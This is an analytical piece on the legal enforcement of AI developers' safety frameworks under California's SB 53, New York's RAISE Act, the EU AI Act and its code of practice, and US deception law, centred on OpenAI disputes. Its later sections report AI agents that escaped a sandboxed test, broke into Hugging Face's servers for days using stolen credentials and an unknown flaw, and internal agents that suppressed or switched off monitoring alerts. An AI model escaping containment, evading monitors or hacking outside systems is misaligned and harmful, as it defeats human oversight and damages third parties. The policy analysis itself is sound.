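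## State laws that hold a developer to its own framework

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them. Breaking these policies, which used to be voluntary, now carries a penalty. Developers can't cancel the statute by agreement, the way Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite their contract.

### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

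Only large developers need a framework. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

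The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The developer describes its own approach to each subject, and the act sets no minimum.

California law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make the framework legally binding. If a company writes that it will test every model for biological weapons risks before release and then skips a test, it has broken the law, even if nobody relied on the promise or lost money.

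The act also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, but that exemption doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework could still have breached it, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

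SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a model that runs for two months without a required safeguard might be one violation or many. The penalty section also doesn't provide for an injunction, so an attorney general who wanted a model withdrawn would need another law. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and California's November suit against OpenAI relies on some of them.

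Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a violation. This covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act on the violation, but not reports to outside evaluators. The law would therefore probably not, by itself, protect an employee dismissed for talking to an outside evaluator, which is what two former OpenAI employees believe happened to them.

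### What the company may still change

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and it can weaken it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification, so it would be enough to say that competitors release models faster, if that were true.

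The 30-day period for publishing a change appears to start when the developer makes the change. A developer could relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 2 March and publish both the rule and the reason on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be checking its conduct against the old rule. The developer would want dated records showing that it changed the rule before the release, because a later change would not cure a breach of the old one.

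The developer may also redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general could therefore seek the full text in an investigation.

### The first alleged breach: GPT-5.3-Codex

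OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

A High rating for cybersecurity triggers several requirements, including safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

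OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

The dispute depends on a table in the Preparedness Framework with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", is in the risk column, which describes how an autonomous model might get past OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. Read by itself, the safeguard entry supports the Midas Project.

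OpenAI can argue that each safeguard counters the risk listed beside it, so a model that cannot create the risk does not need the safeguard. The framework's appendix supports this argument, because it lists a lack of autonomous capability as one ground for concluding that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. But under the appendix, OpenAI is supposed to show that lack through evaluations of long-range autonomy. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of this kind and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

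The system card also contains evidence against OpenAI. Testers at CAISI observed the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. And OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to hacking than to autonomy. It assumed the model might be dangerously good at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model was not autonomous because it had no evidence that it was.

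If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would struggle to show that it complied. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it admits that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, though a judge might accept OpenAI's. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Calvin also signed Not For Private Gain's September report on OpenAI, so his criticism and the report's are not independent. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which can choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one line before the release. Seven months later, according to Not For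 Private Gain, the framework still had its April 2025 wording.

California's attorney general never publicly took a side. In February, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. A multistate letter to OpenAI that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) posted in August is about the Hugging Face breach. California's November complaint does not list SB 53 among the statutes on its title page.

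The breach undermined OpenAI's defence for later models. The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). By then, however, OpenAI had designated a different document as the one SB 53 requires it to follow.

### OpenAI's second framework

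OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The company says the document is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code of practice. The Preparedness Framework still covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "narrower, weaker" than the old one. The table compares the clauses that matter most for this claim.

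| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Stricter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous level of capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Preparedness |
| Second-highest level, cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | No matching requirement | Preparedness |
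| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that substantially advance capabilities | Covers internal use "in some cases" | Preparedness |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" third parties if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and this is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Preparedness, slightly |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, assesses capabilities and safeguards | Makes recommendations, can propose changes to the text | Preparedness |
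| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological, manipulation and wider loss of control | Governance |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Governance |
| Changing the text | Leadership decides; no deadline for publication | Material changes go to the SSC for oversight; publication with reasons within 30 days | Governance |

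The most important difference is that only the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not treat as its SB 53 framework, expressly requires the company to stop development at the top level of cyber capability. Both documents describe that level in almost the same words. Under the newer text, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development". This implies that a model with unacceptable risk would not be approved, but an attorney general would have to derive a duty to stop from that implication. The difference soon mattered in practice, because in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the top level.

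The group's point about outside testing is weaker, because OpenAI could already decide that no outside test was warranted, so replacing "will" with "may" changes little. The Safety Advisory Group also loses less than the comparison suggests, because OpenAI's leadership could always overrule it, and the new framework refers readers to the old one for details of how the company decides on deployment.

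OpenAI's new framework covers fewer internal uses but more kinds of risk, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, matching California's. So far, it imposes few firm duties for the added risks. OpenAI sets no capability levels for manipulation and describes most of its levels for loss of control as "exploratory".

"Weaker" fairly describes what OpenAI must do once a model becomes dangerous. The group concludes that the omissions cast serious doubt on the company's commitment to the older practices. A more ordinary explanation is that a company has a reason to include only the legally required rules in a document it can be fined for violating. OpenAI may well intend to keep the other promises, but it has made them harder to enforce.

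The phrase "in some cases" could still expose OpenAI to a penalty under SB 53. The act requires a framework to describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use. OpenAI's new framework covers internal deployment only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An attorney general could argue that this coverage is too narrow and that OpenAI has therefore published a document that does not comply with the act.

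California's attorney general might also try to enforce the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and this older document fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would answer that the act requires only "a" framework and that it has publicly designated a different document. The attorney general could avoid that argument by relying on the act's ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, the claim could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document is the official framework.

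### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so older summaries may describe duties that no longer exist. Illinois's SB 315 was presumably still pending in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed all three that month among "recent and pending state laws", and the other two were already law. SB 315's terms need checking against the final text.

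| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Check the final text |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new text with reasons within 30 days | The same | Check the final text |
| Independent audit | Not required; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | Not required | Check the final text |
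| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Check the final text |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Check the final text |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Check the final text |

New York's law matters even if it imposes the same duties as California's, because it adds a second enforcer. If California's attorney general declined to act on a case like that of GPT-5.3-Codex, New York's could bring a case under her own state's law once it takes effect. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

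Neither deadline applies if the law does not count an event as an incident. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls is also reportable if it happens in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to KQED, OpenAI's models got out in the Hugging Face breach by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which OpenAI could argue isn't deception.

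A month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had lobbied against in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, objected that such rules could protect established laboratories by raising their smaller competitors' costs. But if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt.

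### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 acknowledges this and gives way to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. The act also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so the terms of a Pentagon contract could displace part of it even if Congress does nothing. (California does its own overriding: SB 53 displaces any rules on the same subject that its cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.)

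Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that September, he justified it partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In December President Trump responded to such state laws with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute, so a developer that stopped following its framework because of the order would still risk a penalty.

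Two proposals for a federal law appeared in early June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build a national law from rules that states have already adopted. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also calls for making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

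Neither had become law by late August. At that time, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expected a national law in early 2027, after a new Congress takes office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He wanted that law to include mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's clarification of its position but complained about the company's "obsession" with reverse federalism.

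The effect of a federal law on developers would depend on what replaced the state duties. If Congress copied SB 53's duty to follow a published framework but gave enforcement only to a federal agency, developers would still have to follow their frameworks, but state attorneys general could no longer seek penalties under these acts. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing such a duty, OpenAI could withdraw its Frontier Governance Framework in the United States without breaching those laws.

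## The EU code of practice: signing, leaving and being held to it

Even if Congress overrode the state laws, a developer with customers in Europe would still have similar duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published in July 2025. A developer can leave the code at any time, but the Act still applies to it as long as it sells its models in Europe.

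### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Article 53 of the Act requires nearly all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure under Article 55.

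The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

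These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models and the power to fine their providers are already in force. Some companies may have mistaken the amendment for a general delay.

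The code's transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the code is adequate, so a company can rely on it to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

A signatory that ignores part of the code loses its easiest proof of compliance and would have to show in some other way that it met the Act's requirement, but it hasn't automatically broken the law. The distinction between breaking the code and breaking the Act matters most where the code is more specific. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI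 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing but doesn't specify who must do it. Signatories promise in the code to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission would therefore have a harder case against a company that used only its own testers if that company had never signed the code.

### What a signatory promises on safety

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Under the first, a company adopts a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which must include:

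- the levels of risk it distinguishes, and its reasons for treating a risk as acceptable;
- the safeguards it would need at each level;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders can influence its decision to go ahead with a model, and how;
- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it updates the framework and decides that a new version is final.

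A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Before the release, it must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. As with the Seoul pledge, the company sets its own standard for what is acceptable, but under the code it must justify that standard to a regulator that can ask for evidence.

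A signatory may change its framework without anyone's approval. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Once a model is on the market, the company must also review the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. A serious incident can be such a reason.

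Developers must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their unredacted framework and any update within five business days of confirming it. A developer that relaxed a rule on Monday 1 March 2027 would have to send the new text by the following Monday, whereas SB 53 would give it 30 days to publish. The code guarantees the unredacted text only to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy both the code and SB 53.

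The company also commits to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to report serious incidents. It has five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, while California generally allows 15 days for safety incidents.

### Declining, signing one chapter and leaving

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone with enough authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, can sign the code, and there is no deadline for doing so. The AI Office also promised to treat companies that had not carried out every measure immediately after signing as acting in good faith, but it didn't say for how long.

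Meta declined to sign. It objected that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to report the measures they have taken and explain why these are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

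xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It can rely on the code for its duties under Article 55, but must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Some chapters may suit a company's existing practice better than others, and signing in part lets it choose.

The European Commission confirms that a signatory "may withdraw their signature to the Code at any time", and mentions no notice period or need to give a reason. A developer that withdrew a week after a serious incident would, like Meta, have to justify its safety measures from scratch, probably while the AI Office was already asking about the incident. Withdrawal would not excuse any earlier breach of the Act.

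A company that leaves may also give up some protection against fines. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account the commitments the company made in a code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Firms can leave the code almost unnoticed. The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, down from 28 in an earlier version. Eight small firms have disappeared from the list and one has joined, and the list includes no explanation for the changes. A large developer's exit would attract more attention, but a counterparty relying on a signature should still check the current list.

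The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, so a stricter version would bind only the companies that accept it. But if the Commission stopped treating the old version as adequate, a company that refused the new one would lose most of the benefit of having signed.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

The AI Office usually begins informally, through the "technical compliance dialogues" it has held with providers since 2025. It intends to use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

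The Commission's first formal power is to request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider must supply and the deadline. The provider can be fined for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer, even if its model complies with the Act.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member states, if the information it received was insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The article also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

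Using this power requires skilled staff. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

The European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces the text that lets the Commission request changes from providers. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

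The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information, access or changes. It doesn't have to, so a provider can't insist on a dialogue to gain time.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the amount depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. Even a small fraction of €300 million would far exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

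Only the Commission can use these powers against providers of general-purpose models. But a business that builds a provider's model into its own product can file a complaint under Article 89, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out. The AI Office can open an inquiry based on the complaint. It has also launched a tool for whistleblowers.

### Commitments that the Commission makes binding

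During a structured dialogue under Article 93, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take measures against that risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

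A promise that the Commission has made binding is much harder to abandon than a signature on the code. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model is dangerously good at hacking, and the provider offers to restrict the model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity it has verified. If this is only a rule in the provider's own framework, the provider can change it and send the AI Office its reasons. Once the Commission has made the offer binding, the provider's chief executive and board cannot withdraw it on their own. The provider must persuade the Commission to change the decision or ask the EU's courts to annul it.

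Article 93 doesn't specify how long commitments last or when the Commission may reopen a case, so the decision that makes them binding should settle both points. It is also not entirely clear that the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a commitment. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, Article 101 requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine. It lists failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93 as a ground for a fine, but not the breach of a commitment that a provider offered. The Commission could argue that breaking a binding decision infringes the Act anyway. Competition law avoids this argument by listing the breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer Windows users the choice of browsers it had promised.

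The Commission does not appear to have made any AI developer's commitments binding by early December 2026.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he probably had better access to the documents. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

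The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For some AI systems, a company needn't answer a "simple" request, but Mondaq warns that a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring one.

By mid-September the Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

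Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. "Investigating" may suggest a more advanced procedure than the Commission has described, since nearly four weeks later Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step.

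On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest company will fail to report some of the most worrying incidents.

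It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and that the exemption can't apply to a model that was already on sale when it escaped. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model the company had never released.

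OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which requires them to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not fine either company for failing to manage risks before release, and either could end that commitment by withdrawing its signature.

In an open letter, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the EU must be able to verify providers' claims about their own models, because the most demanding duties depend on those claims. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal evaluation of any model under these powers.

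## Enforcing a public promise as deception

OpenAI can leave the EU code by withdrawing its signature, and its leadership can rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Neither step changes what the company has already told people. Suppose a developer says on its website that it monitors every test of a dangerous model, but it monitors only half of them. A state could sue the developer for deception, even though no customer has a contractual right to that monitoring.

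The developer could correct this by monitoring all its tests or by deleting the sentence. Deception law therefore promotes honesty about safety more than safety itself, although a court can order a company that has deceived people to change its practices as well as the claims on its website.

### What a regulator has to prove

According to the law firm Reed Smith, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect the consumer's decision about a product or service. The second condition is called materiality. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

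California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, and each is a separate ground for suing. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Courts use more than one test of unfairness, and a common one is whether the practice's harm outweighs its usefulness. "Fraudulent" has a much broader meaning than in ordinary fraud law, because the state only has to show that the public is likely to be deceived.

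| | Section 5 of the FTC Act | California's UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Only the FTC | The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers; also anyone who lost money or property because of the practice |
| Orders | An order to stop, often with conditions that last for years | An injunction and the return of customers' money; the attorney general can also ask for profits |
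| Penalties | Usually none for a first violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, in suits by public lawyers only |

The FTC cannot fine companies for most first violations, but it can place them under orders that commonly last twenty years and fine them for each breach. If a company misdescribed its monitoring, an order could give it a binding duty to monitor, which it did not have when the promise was only on its website.

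Private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property, which keeps out most members of the public. Four advocacy groups are about to test that rule with the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, which seeks an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that acted without human control. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is challenging, provided the work isn't just preparation for the lawsuit.

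### Why voluntary pledges may be enforceable

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued that the companies' voluntary commitments, announced by the White House in July 2023, could be enforced, although most commentators described them as unenforceable. The law firm pointed out that senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and that several companies had repeated and explained them on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the promise appears, and the states have nearly identical powers.

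Kelley Drye's best precedents concern data protection. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes. The firm concedes that many of the AI commitments are vague or concern the future. But it considers some specific enough to enforce already, such as the promises to test models for listed risks and to report publicly on what the models can and can't do.

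The Cato Institute and Arnold & Porter have since made the same point about the White House Accord of 2026. The point is correct but limited, because the precedents are narrower than they look. Many of the data protection cases involved companies that claimed a certification that had lapsed or never existed, which the FTC could prove from a public list. The nearest equivalent under the Accord would be a company falsely announcing that it had hired an independent auditor. A company that signed a statement that every developer "should" have an auditor has told consumers very little about itself.

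Courts have also had few chances to examine the theory because most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as the firm Kelley Drye acknowledges. The firm predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the 2023 commitments, but more than three years later, the FTC appears to have brought no case based on them.

### How a company could defend itself

A company's most obvious defence is that the promise was too vague to mislead anyone. Courts call such claims puffery, sales talk that no reasonable person takes as fact. "We are committed to safety" is probably puffery, while "we monitor every internal test" is not. The FTC can answer that it judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary consumer, even if a contracts lawyer could read the wording more narrowly. A page that describes a sealed test environment, automated monitors and a safety team may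 leave readers believing that no dangerous model runs unmonitored, even if no single sentence promises that.

The puffery defence gives developers another reason to write vaguely, although a developer that keeps its descriptions up to date risks little by being specific.

A developer could also argue that it meant the promise when it made it. If it said in January that it would have outsiders test its next model, and changed its plans in June, the January statement may have been an honest account of its intentions. In an ordinary fraud case, this defence would usually succeed unless the plaintiff proved that the company never intended to keep its word. The defence is weaker under Section 5 and the UCL, neither of which requires intent. It fails if the company leaves the January statement online after June, because people who read it then are learning about a plan the company has dropped.

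Materiality is the hardest point for a regulator to prove, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker guards experimental models. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to consumers and treats safety claims as important, but a court could decide that "safety" covers only the product the customer is buying. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier might well ask how the developer contains its agents, so a regulator would do better to rely on statements addressed to business customers. The most difficult case is harm to people who have never used the product. If an escaped agent breaks into their computers, they are harmed, but no misleading statement influenced anything they bought.

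### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model OpenAI had not released. According to the state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the test environment was supposed to have no route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous attacks. The agents got out and, the Associated Press reports, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

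The attorneys general warned OpenAI in their letter of 4 August that they intended to take "decisive action". California announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November it sued the OpenAI nonprofit and the PBC.

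The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public in several related ways. The table lists the assurances he attributes to the company alongside the facts he alleges.

| What OpenAI told the public | What California says happened |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and experimented with models |
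| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment |
| It monitored its models robustly | It says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

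These assurances are much more specific than a promise to serve humanity, so OpenAI will find it hard to dismiss all of them as puffery. But the complaint's introduction paraphrases them, and at trial the state will need the exact words and dates, because a statement about oversight could have been accurate when OpenAI published it and become false later.

It will also have to settle what an ordinary reader understands by "oversight". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that the evaluator METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. OpenAI could truthfully say that a monitor was always running and still mislead a reader who took this to mean that staff were watching and would step in.

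OpenAI's own records may be the state's best evidence, including the staff advice in June that there was no need to stop the evaluation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That disclosure helps the state show that the monitoring was weak, but it also gives OpenAI some protection, because customers who read it can no longer say the company hid the problem from them.

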